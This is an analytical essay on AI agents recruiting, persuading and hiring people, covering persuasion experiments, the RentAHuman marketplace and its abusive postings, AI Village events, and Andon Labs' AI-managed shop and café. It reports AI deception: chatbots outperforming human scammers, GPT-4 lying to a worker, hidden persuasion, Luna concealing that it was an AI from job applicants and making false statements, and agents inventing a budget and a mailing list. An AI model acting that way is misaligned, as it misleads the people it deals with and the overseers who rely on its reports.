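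Deception may work better when the deceiver has time to build trust. *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* (Prada, 2026) describes a simulated "pig-butchering" scam, in which the scammer befriends people before asking them for money. Participants trusted the chatbot more than the human scammers and were more likely to do what it asked. Agreeing to a request in a simulation is very different from handing over one's savings, but the result suggests that an AI can form the kind of relationship that such requests depend on.

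### Easy requests, made to a captive audience

Nearly everything people did in these experiments took a minute or two and carried little risk. Someone who signs a petition may get unwanted emails, and someone who donates loses at most a few pounds. The Freedom Summer volunteers risked their lives, and the experiments don't show how many more people an AI could have persuaded to join them.

Participants also acted as soon as the conversation ended, so the experiments didn't test whether people follow through later, which is one of the hardest steps in recruitment. In the Dutch study, more than half of those who wanted to demonstrate stayed at home. Someone who promises an AI on Tuesday to photograph a notice on Saturday has four days to forget, get busy or ask a friend whether the request sounds strange. Helping people make a concrete plan worked well in the petition experiments and might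 help with delayed tasks too, but the researchers tested it on an action that took one click.

As in the obedience experiments, participants could also trust that somebody had checked the request. Because the researchers paid them to hold the conversation, almost all finished it, whereas a stranger contacted outside a study can stop replying.

### A bot that asked strangers for ideas

An older experiment contacted people who hadn't signed up to take part. *Botivist* (Savage, Monroy-Hernandez and Hollerer, 2015) used automated Twitter accounts, identified as bots in their profiles, to ask for ideas about fighting corruption in Latin America. The software found people who had just mentioned corruption or impunity in Spanish and wrote to them in groups of three.

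The program sent 376 of these messages to about 1,130 people, and 175 of them (roughly one in six) replied. More than 80% of those who replied made relevant suggestions. This was a good result for a simple program with prewritten answers that didn't pay people or pretend to be human. The program picked people who were already talking about the subject, much as an agent might look for existing supporters.

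The plainest request worked best. A simple question about whether people could work together on solutions got a reply 81% of the time. The rate fell to 43% when the message added that cities might improve, to 30% when it warned that they might suffer, and to 21% when it came with a slogan about solidarity. (A post about the project on the website of Data & Society (2015), a research institute, gives a response rate of over 80% for all the messages, but the paper reports 45% overall.)

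Savage and colleagues note that these appeals are known to work when people make them face to face. According to Data & Society, some recipients responded by questioning whether bots should be involved in activism. A call for solidarity may sound insincere from a bot that has nothing at stake. But the experiment did not compare bots with human recruiters, so the same appeals might have failed on Twitter even if people had sent them.

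Most of those who replied were already involved in online activism or marketing, and they only had to post a message. The experiment is also more than a decade old. People now have far more experience with useful chatbots and automated spam, which could make them more or less willing to reply.

### Getting people into the conversation

Ben Tappin, a co-author of both the petition and the debating papers, thinks researchers pay too much attention to how persuasive a message is. In *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, he argues that the number of people who see a message varies far more than its effect on each person. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the best messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. For example, an appeal that persuades 20% of the 100 people who see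 it gets 20 to act, while one that persuades 2% of 10,000 gets 200.

If one in 100 strangers who receive an agent's message is willing to talk for seven minutes, the agent would have to write to about 500 people for each extra signature, at the rate in the second petition experiment. The people who agree to talk would probably be more sympathetic than average, which could make the conversations more effective, but more of them might also have signed anyway.

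Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service for their study, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, and gave 3,160 Americans four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation at the end with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

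The open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as the 0.034 from eight weeks of hidden persuasion. Although the researchers paid people to use the service and added features that encouraged talk about the economy, 40% of the group never came across the subject. Limited exposure explains only part of the difference, because the researchers estimate an effect of just 0.068 even among people who received the chatbot's arguments, perhaps because a passing mention is much weaker than a full discussion.

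Users of the persuasive chatbot were also slightly more likely to say that it was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. The experiment measured opinions, so it doesn't show how people would have responded to a request to act. But an assistant that tried to get its own users to run errands for it would face a similar choice between asking rarely and revealing its aim.

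Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI were as persuasive in practice as in studies, its effects should be visible by now, since every political campaign and intelligence agency can use it, but he finds no evidence of them. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also doubts that the advantage holds outside the lab, but stresses that this is hard to know. The lack of evidence means less for covert operations, which try to leave no trace, than for campaigns, which would have good reasons to advertise a success.

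Tappin's argument is strongest for a recruiter who needs a crowd. An agent that needs only ten photographs can choose whom to contact, as in the Twitter experiment, and talk at the same time with everyone who answers. It could also ask a group's leader to pass on the request.

An agent could also use money to get around the problem. The researchers paid thousands of people about £12 an hour to talk with an AI, and an agent with a payment card could do the same. Or it could skip the persuasion and pay people to do the task, using a website where they are already looking for work.

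## The market where agents post jobs for people

RentAHuman is a website where AI agents can hire people for physical jobs, such as collecting a parcel or photographing a shop. Two software engineers, Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani, launched it on 1 February 2026. Liteplo built it in a day and a half by having AI write the code, according to Becher's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (2026).

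### How an agent hires someone

Suppose an agent needs a photograph of the notice outside one of the ten town halls. Its owner first connects it to RentAHuman, either through an ordinary interface for software or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools. The agent can then search people's profiles by skill, location and hourly rate.

If somebody suitable lives nearby, the agent can message and book that person directly. Otherwise it posts a job, which the site calls a bounty, with a price, instructions and a description of the proof it wants. People apply, and the agent assigns the job to one of them. The worker does the job and uploads the proof, such as a photograph with its time or location attached. The platform holds the payment in escrow until the agent approves the proof, then releases it and takes a cut. Agents can pay by card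 or in a digital currency tied to the dollar, and owners can limit what their agents spend, according to API Evangelist's *Rentahuman* (2026).

In the GPT-4 test on TaskRabbit, a researcher had to click and type for the model, but on RentAHuman an agent can carry out these steps itself. It still has to judge whether the photograph shows the right notice, which some agents can't do.

In March 2026, an agent called Lobsty Klawfman hired a man in Puerto Vallarta, Mexico, for $270 to put a lobster back in the sea. Its anonymous operators told Wilkins (*Why Does Every Case of AI Hiring a Human Feel Like…*) that the agent had come up with the job on its own, emailed several of about 70 candidates and chosen one. The agent couldn't see pictures or video, so the operators had to tell it that the man's footage didn't show the moment he released the lobster. It then scolded him publicly. The agent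 announced that it had released the money, but the man wrote that he had worked for two days without getting paid. The operators said a fault in the site might be to blame.

### Many profiles, few jobs

RentAHuman reported about 539,000 registered workers after two weeks and, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), more than 776,000 by July. RentAHuman's homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, claimed more than 787,000 profiles in early December 2026. About two-thirds of those profiles therefore date from the first two weeks, when the site was in the news, and the total has barely grown since July.

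People can create a profile for free and never return to the site. *There was a request for sex, but that's not my field* (2026), an article on the technology site devby, reports that a search by country that February found 30 people in Ukraine, 26 in Poland and five in Latvia. An agent that wanted photographs from ten Polish towns would probably not have found someone near each one.

Completed jobs are much rarer than profiles. Tani put their number at more than 5,500 by March, when the site had about 590,000 workers, or roughly one job for every 107 people. The December homepage gives no figure for completed jobs.

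Even the number of jobs on offer is easy to misread. On 20 February the homepage advertised 12,049 "total bounties", but when Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded every public posting that day, they got only 303. One posting can have places for hundreds of workers, and the 303 postings had exactly 12,049 places in total, so the homepage was apparently counting places. The press figures are probably counts of places too, including Becher's 11,300 active jobs for March and the "more than 11,000 job ads" in Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks*.

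### What 303 postings reveal

Of the 303 postings, 204 came through the website, 52 through the ordinary software interface and 47 through MCP. The last two are programmatic channels, and together they account for 99 postings, or 32.7%. The platform labels each posting's channel according to how the poster logged in, so posters can't choose the label.

The labels record how a job reached the site but not who decided to post it. Mehta and Deshkumar call 32.7% a lower bound, which is right for automated posting, since they would have missed any software that used the web pages, but not for autonomous agents, since people may have decided to post many of the 99 jobs. Going by the paper's figures, the share also fell from about 39% between 5 and 9 February to about 24% afterwards, so some of the early activity was probably people trying out something new.

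The median posting offered $25 per worker, and more than a third offered less than $10. Pay ranged from $1 to $1,000 per worker. These figures exclude two joke postings of about $1 million each.

More surprisingly, people could do 91.7% of the jobs from anywhere, even though the site offers agents people to act for them in the physical world. The paper counts 14 jobs that required someone to be in a particular place and reports them as 8.3% of the total, but 14 of 303 is 4.6%. On either figure, at most one in 12 postings required physical presence, which is what an agent most needs a person for.

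Few jobs were filled, but the paper gives inconsistent figures. According to the text, 295 of the 303 postings were at least partly filled. That can't be right, because the paper's list of postings by status has only 85 that were assigned, partly filled or completed. The 295 is evidently the number of places filled, out of 12,049, which is a rate of 2.4%. A table in the paper puts the rate at 0.8%. The number of applications also differs, at 50,953 in the text and 29,953 in the table. The lower figure is the sum of the table's three channels, but that doesn't prove it correct.

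Whichever total is used, people sent between 100 and 175 applications for each filled place, and the median posting received 29 applications. So plenty of people were willing to work for agents, but posters rarely hired them.

Some posters may have got work done without hiring anyone. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed the page, and sent a screenshot as proof. The poster never accepted the application or paid. Of the 37 postings marked "completed", 35 had no filled places. Mehta and Deshkumar take this as a sign that the practice is widespread, but a single test is weak evidence, and some posters may have closed jobs they no longer needed. If the practice is common, the count of filled places understates how much work people did.

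### Signs that software was posting

Mehta and Deshkumar looked for three signs of automation. The first was jobs posted in bursts. The median gap between consecutive postings was four minutes in the programmatic channels and 34 minutes on the website. The busiest MCP account posted 20 jobs under three different names, typically 28 seconds apart.

They also found 55 groups of postings with nearly identical titles, which suggests that posters were filling in templates.

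The third sign was that some posters had workers send their results directly to software. One system posted a job that involved phoning a public library, confirming its opening hours and submitting the answer to a web address where a program would collect it. Some of the addresses it gave always point to whichever computer opens them, so a worker who tried one would have reached their own machine. Probably nobody had checked the text before it was posted, and the system didn't fully work.

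Together these signs make it very likely that software posted many of the jobs. They don't show whether a model chose to hire somebody, because a person could write one template and have a simple script post it 20 times. A few postings look more like an agent's own idea. An account named "Cursor Agent", after an AI programming tool, posted seven software and design jobs, perhaps without the programmer knowing. Another offered $90 for the design of a robot shell and explained, "I need a body." But a person pretending to be a robot could also have written that. Mehta and Deshkumar have direct evidence of people using the site for abuse, but they regard their evidence of agents acting beyond their instructions as only suggestive.

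### Six kinds of abuse

Two researchers separately labeled every posting as a security concern or not, and disagreed on only 24. After settling those, they sorted the postings that were security concerns into six classes.

| Class | Postings | What the poster wanted | Median pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and checking | 12 | Photographs of places, or facts confirmed by phone or in person | $10 |
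| Account fraud | 8 | Accounts opened in bulk for somebody else | $13 |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | Follows and comments | $1 |
| Referral fraud | 5 | Sign-ups that earn the poster a bonus | $4 |
| Identity proxy | 4 | A stand-in for another person at work | $60 an hour |
| Getting past login checks | 1 | Help with one-time security codes | $60 |

These classes add up to 35 postings, or 12% of the total, but the paper's test of simple screening rules counts 51 abusive postings, or 17%. The paper also gives $25 per worker as the median price of abuse, but that is the median for all jobs on the site, and most of the abusive ones paid less.

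The largest class is less alarming than its name suggests. Seven of its 12 postings were the calls about a library's opening hours, and another was for a photograph of a glacier. Mehta and Deshkumar also flagged a job, posted by an MCP account called "Clawdia", to meet a man outside a venue in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. They include such jobs because someone planning a crime could use the same method, but that is true of almost any errand. One posting, for workers to find a named person in San Francisco and make contact face to face, is worrying in itself.

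The most obvious frauds often appear to have been posted by people rather than agents. The clearest example in the identity class offered $60 an hour for about 30 hours of attending job interviews and daily meetings as somebody else, with "discretion". That listing came through the website, as did a request for newly created email accounts, which drew 87 applications.

Online labor markets had these problems long before agents used them. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that found abuse in about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, a higher share than on RentAHuman. Their study therefore doesn't show that a market for agents attracts more abuse than one for people. Still, RentAHuman was doing little to stop abuse in its first weeks, when a posting that asked for 100 accounts could stay up until it ended.

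### Who is the boss?

Each posting has a field for the type of poster, which was set to "human" in 300 of the 303 postings. These included all 99 postings from programmatic channels, so workers could not use the field to identify those postings. Posters could also change their display names at any time.

Workers can make the opposite mistake, believing that an agent is behind a job when a human is. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes the two days that Reece Rogers, a WIRED reporter, spent looking for work on the site. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers to the AI company Anthropic. A human was using the job to promote a startup, though it looked like a gift from one AI to the makers of another.

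The legal position is no clearer. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so it can't be a party to a contract. The Iranian lawyer who wrote the JURIST commentary asks whether the worker's contract is then with the agent's developer, the account owner or the platform. An unpaid worker would need to know, as would a prosecutor if the job turned out to be part of a crime.

### Two days' work for nothing

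Rogers earned nothing. No agent contacted him, even after he cut his rate to $5 an hour, so he applied for jobs himself. When he hesitated over the flowers, Adi sent him ten messages in 24 hours and emailed him, which put him off. He then took a job putting up flyers for 50 cents each. His contact changed the meeting point while he was in a taxi, and when he arrived the flyers weren't ready. Every job he tried turned out to be advertising for AI startups.

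A woman interviewed under a changed name for *There was a request for sex, but that's not my field* paid $9.99 for a verified profile. All three offers she received asked her to download files, and her antivirus program warned her about the first. David Montgomery, an engineer with one of the site's most viewed profiles, also got mostly spam, some of it with dangerous links, according to The Debrief's *Are AI Agents Hiring Humans to Do ‘Meatspace’ Tasks*.

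All these accounts date from February, when the site was a few weeks old, and journalists had a reason to write about failure. But they fit the shortage of real jobs in the data, and they suggest that an honest agent would have to compete with many scammers for workers' trust. Landes reports in *Rent-a-Human* that one early errand, collecting a parcel from a post office for $40, attracted 30 applicants and still hadn't been done.

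### A publicity stunt or a useful tool?

Much of the early activity was publicity. The best-known jobs paid people to stand in public with a sign saying that an AI had hired them, which advertised the site. Wilkins concludes that RentAHuman looks more like a platform for marketing stunts than a labor market.

The company's early income may have come mainly from people hoping for work. Liteplo claims $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue after two weeks in *RentAHuman*, the company's page on the website of the startup investor Y Combinator. Customers paid no subscription, but workers could pay $9.99 a month for verification. If those subscriptions accounted for all of the revenue, about 2,000 people were paying to improve their chances at a few hundred postings.

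Chris Benner, who studies technology and work at the University of California, Santa Cruz, told Nature that the agents were only following people's instructions and spending people's money. The Debrief quotes his view that the site is something of a gimmick. He is probably right about most of the postings, but any agent that works for someone else starts with somebody's instructions and spends somebody's money, so the test of its ability is how much of the work it can manage itself. The lobster job suggests that in March one agent could choose a worker and give him orders but needed help to see what he had done.

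There is also some evidence of real demand. Semafor reported that an agent helping to run a convention noticed the beer was running low and paid a person to bring more. The company says it has since used the site to collect data for AI and robotics firms, such as recordings of household chores, and to help an AI manage a laundromat. These are the company's own claims, made to attract customers, and it doesn't say how often people had to intervene.

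The site now also seeks human customers. Its December homepage offers sign campaigns, product tests and comparisons of designs, and lets customers choose a worker themselves or have an agent choose. RentAHuman could therefore succeed as a business without showing that agents are good at hiring.

Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, says people can already use AI to hire workers on any website, and that RentAHuman has "just made it a little easier". This seems about right for an agent that can operate a browser. But ordinary sites often try to block bots, while RentAHuman allows agents, so they don't have to pose as people there.

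Other services also let agents hire people. Human Pages lets agents search for people, check whether they are verified and manage a job from start to finish, according to *mcp-humanpages*, an entry in Glama's directory of tools for agents. Glama also lists a service that hires people in Russia for storefront photographs, address checks and errands. Meanwhile, Amazon announced that it would close Mechanical Turk, its long-running market for small online tasks, on 30 September 2026, according to Quasa's *Amazon Mechanical Turk کی 30 ستمبر کو بندش* (2026).

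These services make it easier for an agent to find, reach and pay people, but having more people listed doesn't help the agent check their work or coordinate people whose tasks depend on one another.

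## Field trials in which agents employed or gathered people

Two organizations have let AI agents attempt longer projects that depended on people. AI Digest runs the AI Village, where agents built on models from several companies pursue goals in public, each with its own computer and internet access. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests agents in real businesses, has put one agent in charge of a shop and another in charge of a café. The village agents mostly looked for volunteers, while the business agents hired staff, so the trials allow a rough comparison of unpaid and paid recruitment.

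No trial included a comparison group, such as a human organizer with the same budget and audience. AI Digest uses a language model to write its summaries of the village's goals, and warns that these may contain mistakes. Accounts from people who were there are more reliable, but only some of the trials have them.

### Money for charity

The table lists four of the projects in which the village's agents asked the public for money or time.

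| Project | Running time | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity drive, April–May 2025 | 66 hours over 38 days | Raise as much as possible | $1,984 |
| Story event, May–June 2025 | 48 hours over 34 days | Gather 100 people | 23 came |
| Park cleanup, February 2026 | 20 hours over 5 days | Get a park cleaned | 13 signed up |
| Showcase, June 2026 | 6 days | Hold a public event | 15 came |

The hours are the time the village was running, not the agents' individual hours added together. During the story project, for example, the agents worked two hours a day for 24 weekdays. Anyone could watch them online and write to them in a public chat.

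In the charity drive, four agents chose Helen Keller International, which provides vitamin A supplements, and later added Malaria Consortium for European donors. They raised $1,481 for the first and $503 for the second, or about $30 for each hour the village ran, according to AI Digest's *Collaboratively choose a charity and raise as much money as you can*. Their most popular appeal was a series of Twitter jokes about mosquito executives panicking over donations to fight malaria.

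The agents had trouble with much simpler tasks. Several typed email subjects into the address field, and they could rarely open one another's documents. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed to keep posting on Twitter. On the last day, the agents could not use either of their Twitter accounts.

The summary gives the amount raised but not the number of donors, so a few enthusiastic followers may have given most of it. The trial does show that agents could get strangers to donate some money to a well-known cause. Donors didn't have to trust the agents much, because the money was for established charities.

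### A reading in the park

The agents had more say in the next goal, which was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. They planned to hire a hall, but over 26 days they sent only eight emails to venues, according to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*. The agents had no money, but one of them, o3, had invented a budget. This came to light when a venue quoted $7,500.

The agents couldn't use a phone either. A visitor to the chat offered to call a library for them, then pointed out that they could book a room there online. Eight days before the event, one of the organizers told them to forget about venues, pick a public park and concentrate on getting people to come. The agents chose Dolores Park in San Francisco.

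o3 told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look up a nonexistent mailing list of 93 people. Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and the agents recorded the list in their memories as something they had lost. All four agents spent four days trying to recover it, although several people told them it wasn't real. Human teams also pass on false rumors, but a human organizer would probably remember whether 93 people had ever signed up.

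Two days before the event, Claude Opus 4 opened the sign-up form and found eight replies, according to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*. It asked two of the people who had replied to host the reading, and both agreed. But Sonnet had also asked for a host on Twitter, and Larissa Schiavo, who answered that message the day before the event, got the job.

Schiavo writes in *PRIMARY HOPE* that she volunteered because she was curious, liked experimenting with AI, didn't mind public speaking and was free that evening. She also thought it would be good to have an example of people responding kindly to a harmless request from AI agents. She worked with Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems could be conscious or deserve rights, so she was not a typical stranger.

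Sonnet replied to her within 15 minutes with the place, the time and a description of the job. Her next three emails went unanswered because the agents had stopped for the day. She decided to go anyway, and brought a laptop and a satellite internet connection. The slides with the story reached her 22 minutes before she was due at the park, along with a QR code that didn't work. During the reading, she found that one branch of the story made no sense, and the agents corrected it while the audience waited.

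About 23 people came. The agents had told Schiavo to expect 20 to 25, which was much closer than their original goal. She writes that the audience was mostly people she knew, including her fiancé and one of her bosses, and others interested in AI safety. One person said they had flown in from Texas. The form had only eight replies two days before the event, so the agents' own sign-up process can't account for most of the audience.

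Schiavo also describes how the agents, while waiting for her answer, listed her in their notes as their "PRIMARY HOPE". She read this and felt dread, then flattery, although she doubted that the agents could feel anything. She knew that people were looking forward to the event, and she takes pride in keeping her word. So the agents could make refusing uncomfortable without being her friends, which research on recruitment would not lead one to expect from software. They probably didn't mean to flatter her, but another agent could do so deliberately.

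### Appeals that strangers ignored

The village's agents did worse when they approached people directly. In September 2025, they tried to test how an AI's personality affects trust, and needed 126 participants. They got 39, partly because CAPTCHAs and website errors blocked their recruiting, AI Digest reports. They then discovered that they had never built the different versions they were supposed to compare, so the 39 responses were useless for the experiment. In October, they emailed more than 50 nonprofits about a tool for people in poverty, and nobody replied.

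The park cleanup in February 2026 began similarly. The agents used public complaint records to choose two littered parks, Devoe Park in the Bronx and Mission Dolores Park in San Francisco. They asked for human helpers through the village's formal channel, but nobody answered. They also spent hours on a sign-up form that didn't work, according to AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!*

The project changed when Alice, a volunteer who went by bearsharktopus-dev, offered to publicize it on Tumblr. She liked the idea of AI that inspires people to do good things nearby. She cleaned a park in Philadelphia on her own initiative, sent before-and-after photographs, and arranged to bring a group of four to the cleanup in New York. Another volunteer said the agents' article on why parks stay dirty had caught their attention.

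Thirteen people signed up, ten of them for Devoe Park. The volunteers arranged much of the gathering themselves, on a website where the agents kept their files. They settled on Saturday at noon before the agents noticed, and Alice wrote, "Now we just need the robots to figure out that everyone's coming." Her group of four was a small case of bloc recruitment, in which people who already form a group join together.

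The agents' instructions for the Devoe Park cleanup gave an address three miles from the park, and the agents found the mistake only two days before the event. They corrected it in dozens of files, but many of their confirmation emails were then quarantined, and the calendar file showed the wrong date. They postponed the San Francisco cleanup after the parks department asked for three or four weeks' notice.

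AI Digest's summary ends on the Friday, so the figure of 13 counts people who had promised to come, whether or not they did. The only cleanup it documents is the one in Philadelphia, which nobody had asked Alice to do.

### The same host, a year later

In June 2026, AI Digest asked four newer agents to organize a public event in San Francisco, and a fifth joined on the second day. This time the agents had far more help. AI Digest assigned Schiavo to assist, and she offered them a choice of two venues, signed the rental agreement, bought supplies and printed signs. Two of her friends helped on the night of the event.

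The agents were also much better organized than those of 2025. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed a wrong street number before it went on the flyers. Claude Fable 5 checked the plans by imagining a shy guest who wouldn't ask for help, and found an activity that such a guest couldn't have finished. Fable was unavailable for the party itself because Anthropic had suspended access to the model after a US export order.

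AI Digest's newsletter went out on the first night and brought the number of people who said they would come to 37. By the day of the event that number was over 70, but only 15 people turned up, in a room for about 150. At most 21% of those who had said yes came, compared with about 40% of those who wanted to go to the Dutch demonstration in 1983. Replying took only a click, so the agents had mainly found people who liked the idea of the event.

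The agents were clumsy once guests arrived. Opus took 69 seconds to respond to its first cue because it was tidying its memory, and another agent fell silent twice, until Schiavo suggested that the others improvise. When a guest held up a coat hanger, three agents looked through the camera and confidently gave three wrong answers: a knife, a piece of cloth and a blank white rectangle. The agents depended on Schiavo to tell them when guests were bored or lost, which a human host could have seen.

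### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Labs began by having agents run vending machines in offices. The agents could ask the company's own staff to restock the machines for a fee, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). In its next project, an agent had to find workers with no connection to the company.

The company signed a three-year lease for Andon Market, which opened in San Francisco in April 2026, and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, was told to open a store and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and commissioned a mural. It manages the store through email, a phone line and security cameras.

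Luna advertised jobs on the job site Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone, offering some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. It turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience. Fortune (2026) reports that the first hires included two full-time workers. Pirate Wires (2026) counts three employees by August, including a part-timer who had been there from the start.

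In the GPT-4 test, the researchers had told the model to hire somebody, but Luna may have started hiring without being told to. Andon Labs wrote in its launch post, quoted in Blooloop's *Andon Market*, that there were employees "because Luna knew that she needed them". But SFist (2026) describes staffing the store as part of the assignment. Even if nobody mentioned staff, hiring them is an obvious part of running a shop, so this is weak evidence that agents will recruit people unprompted for less obvious purposes.

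### What Luna told people about itself

Luna sometimes didn't tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. It said that being an AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because it would confuse people and put off good candidates. On the Andon Market website, however, Luna appears as the owner of "San Francisco's first AI-owned boutique", above links to press coverage. Luna seems to have publicized being an AI to attract customers and played it down to avoid losing applicants.

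The claim to ownership is misleading as well, since Andon Labs holds the lease and pays the staff. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post on the store's site, Luna also denied that a team of engineers was "pulling levers behind a curtain". Luna did approve stock orders and schedule changes without asking anyone, but The Next Web finds that a human prompt came before every important decision so far.

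OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records that Luna monitored its workers and made false statements about what it had done. Luna also tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan to paint the storefront, apparently after choosing the wrong place from a menu. It had a phone line and could have called to check the painter's location.

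Luna's silence about being an AI was less serious than GPT-4's lie to the TaskRabbit worker, because applicants could find out by asking. But Luna still withheld something many people would want to know before accepting a job. Because of this, we also can't infer from the hiring how many applicants would knowingly choose an AI as their boss.

### A manager that forgot its own rules

Luna had more trouble with scheduling than with hiring. SFist reports that Luna failed to schedule any staff for the opening. The Next Web reports that the problem occurred the following day, when Luna lost the list of shifts and emailed every employee to ask whether anyone could come in.

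Workers could also do little when Luna was unavailable. In June two visitors from a Boston hospital, John Torous and Jill Noorily, tried to buy something while the agent was offline, but the employee in the shop didn't have permission to take their money. The visitors exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks before they got two mugs, both broken.

In the best-known episode, in August 2026, an employee lost their job after arriving late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna, the AI manager, was less responsible for the dismissal than OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026) suggests in describing it as the first known case of an AI manager dismissing somebody.

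Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Luna gave the employee warnings and arranged more training, but took no further action until someone at Andon Labs asked it to search its memory for its own rules. It first recommended a formal warning, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*. After the Andon Labs staff member pointed out the earlier warnings, it recommended dismissal. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and told the employee, because Luna thought a conversation would be best.

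The company wrote that Luna "needed a nudge from us". Lukas Petersson, one of its founders, thinks a human manager would have acted much sooner. A remaining employee told Pirate Wires it was the easiest job he had ever had and called his manager "a damn near non-entity".

Luna could check on its staff through the store's cameras, so it could easily have noticed that an employee was late for three of every four shifts. It was too lenient because it didn't keep track of its rules, the warnings and the employee's record at the same time. Better memory might fix that, so agents may not always be such lenient managers.

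By then the store's balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,200, according to Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, and Petersson blamed Luna's leniency. The founders had never expected a profit. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the store except to advertise Andon Labs. An advertising motive would be a fair reason to be wary of the company's claims, though it has also published many unflattering details.

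### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026, managed by an agent called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. Fortune reports that the agent advertised for a barista, read the applications, held interviews by phone and made the offers. One barista got the job after a 30-minute conversation with the AI, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*.

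He said the pay was good, but Mona messaged him at all hours of the night, forgot his requests for time off and regularly asked him to pay for supplies himself. Mona did this last thing despite having its own budget. A member of Andon Labs' staff said the company would have stepped in if Mona had offered poor pay, so the good salary isn't clear evidence of what an unsupervised agent would offer.

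Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a café that had no stove. It suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff explained that the eggs might explode. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the company's description of a "Hall of Shame", a shelf where the baristas displayed Mona's strangest purchases. The staff corrected their manager as well as carrying out its orders. Some would presumably have been less helpful if they had disliked the job or suspected the agent of a harmful aim.

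In another experiment, the journalist Evan Ratliff had AI agents run a startup and let them interview, hire and supervise a human intern. He told Scientific American that "it went poorly".

### Wages and goodwill

Recruiting paid workers was easier than recruiting volunteers in these trials. Luna and Mona found workers among people who were already looking for jobs, so they didn't need an audience or an inspiring cause. Some of the workers also stayed. The part-timer in San Francisco was still there after more than four months, despite a manager that lost schedules and policies, while most of the village's volunteers gave an evening or less.

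However, Andon Labs legally employs everyone who works at the store, guarantees their wages and says that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone. A worker whom Luna forgot to pay could therefore complain to the company. The man who returned a lobster to the sea for an agent on RentAHuman had no such protection when his payment didn't arrive. The store shows that an agent can select and direct staff when a company run by people is legally responsible for employing them. Workers might have been much less willing to rely on an agent that had money but no such company to guarantee their wages.

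The volunteers came from a narrower group. Some had followed the village for months, and Sonnet's Twitter account had more than 400 followers by the end of the story project. Others came through Schiavo's circle, Alice's posts or AI Digest's newsletter. An agent without a public audience would have had to start with cold messages like those that more than 50 nonprofits ignored. The successful appeals mostly drew people who already liked the cause or the idea of helping an AI.

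Novelty certainly helped attract people to the park reading and the café. AI Digest billed the reading as the first event organized by AI, a claim no later event can make. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that the café drew 50 to 80 curious customers a day in its early weeks but had spent most of its budget by May. Novelty explains the shop's hiring less well, because Luna didn't mention it in the job listings and rejected some of the applicants it had attracted.

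### Did newer models do better?

Newer models were clearly better at preparing an event. In April 2025 the agents struggled to address an email, while agents in June 2026 built and tested working websites for their guests within days. The agents made mistakes with addresses in both 2026 projects, but at the showcase an agent caught the error before it misled anyone.

With no budget, the older agents drew 23 people to a park. The newer agents drew 15 to a rented room, with help from an experienced host and a newsletter. Two events are too few to say that recruitment got worse, and the newer agents had six days instead of five weeks. Some people may also have lost interest in AI-run events after a year of hearing about them.

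Andon Labs' earlier trials also had mixed results. The company had worked with Anthropic on a shop in Anthropic's lunchroom, where the first agent lost money and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. A later version with a newer model and better tools largely stopped losing money, according to The Next Web, but remained naive about contracts and impostors. Because the model and tools changed together, the improvement can't be credited to the model alone.

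Luna's record also understates what the best agents could do by August 2026, because the village was already using stronger Claude models in June. A stronger model would probably have remembered the attendance policy and might have kept the store open when the schedule went missing. It would still have needed somebody to sign the lease. The 55 or more people who said they would come to the showcase and didn't would have had no more reason to come if a stronger model had invited them.

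## People who acted on a chatbot's word

Most volunteers in the AI Village spent an evening or less helping its agents. A few other people have done much more for a chatbot they had come to love or trust, and some of them died. In these cases, nobody had given the chatbot a goal that required human help. The person had started the conversation, so the chatbot didn't have to find or reach anyone.

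### A truck that never came

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida, began using Google's chatbot Gemini in August 2025 for help with his writing. He died by suicide on 2 October. In March 2026 his father, Joel Gavalas, sued Google in federal court in California. Most of the public account of the case comes from the father's complaint.

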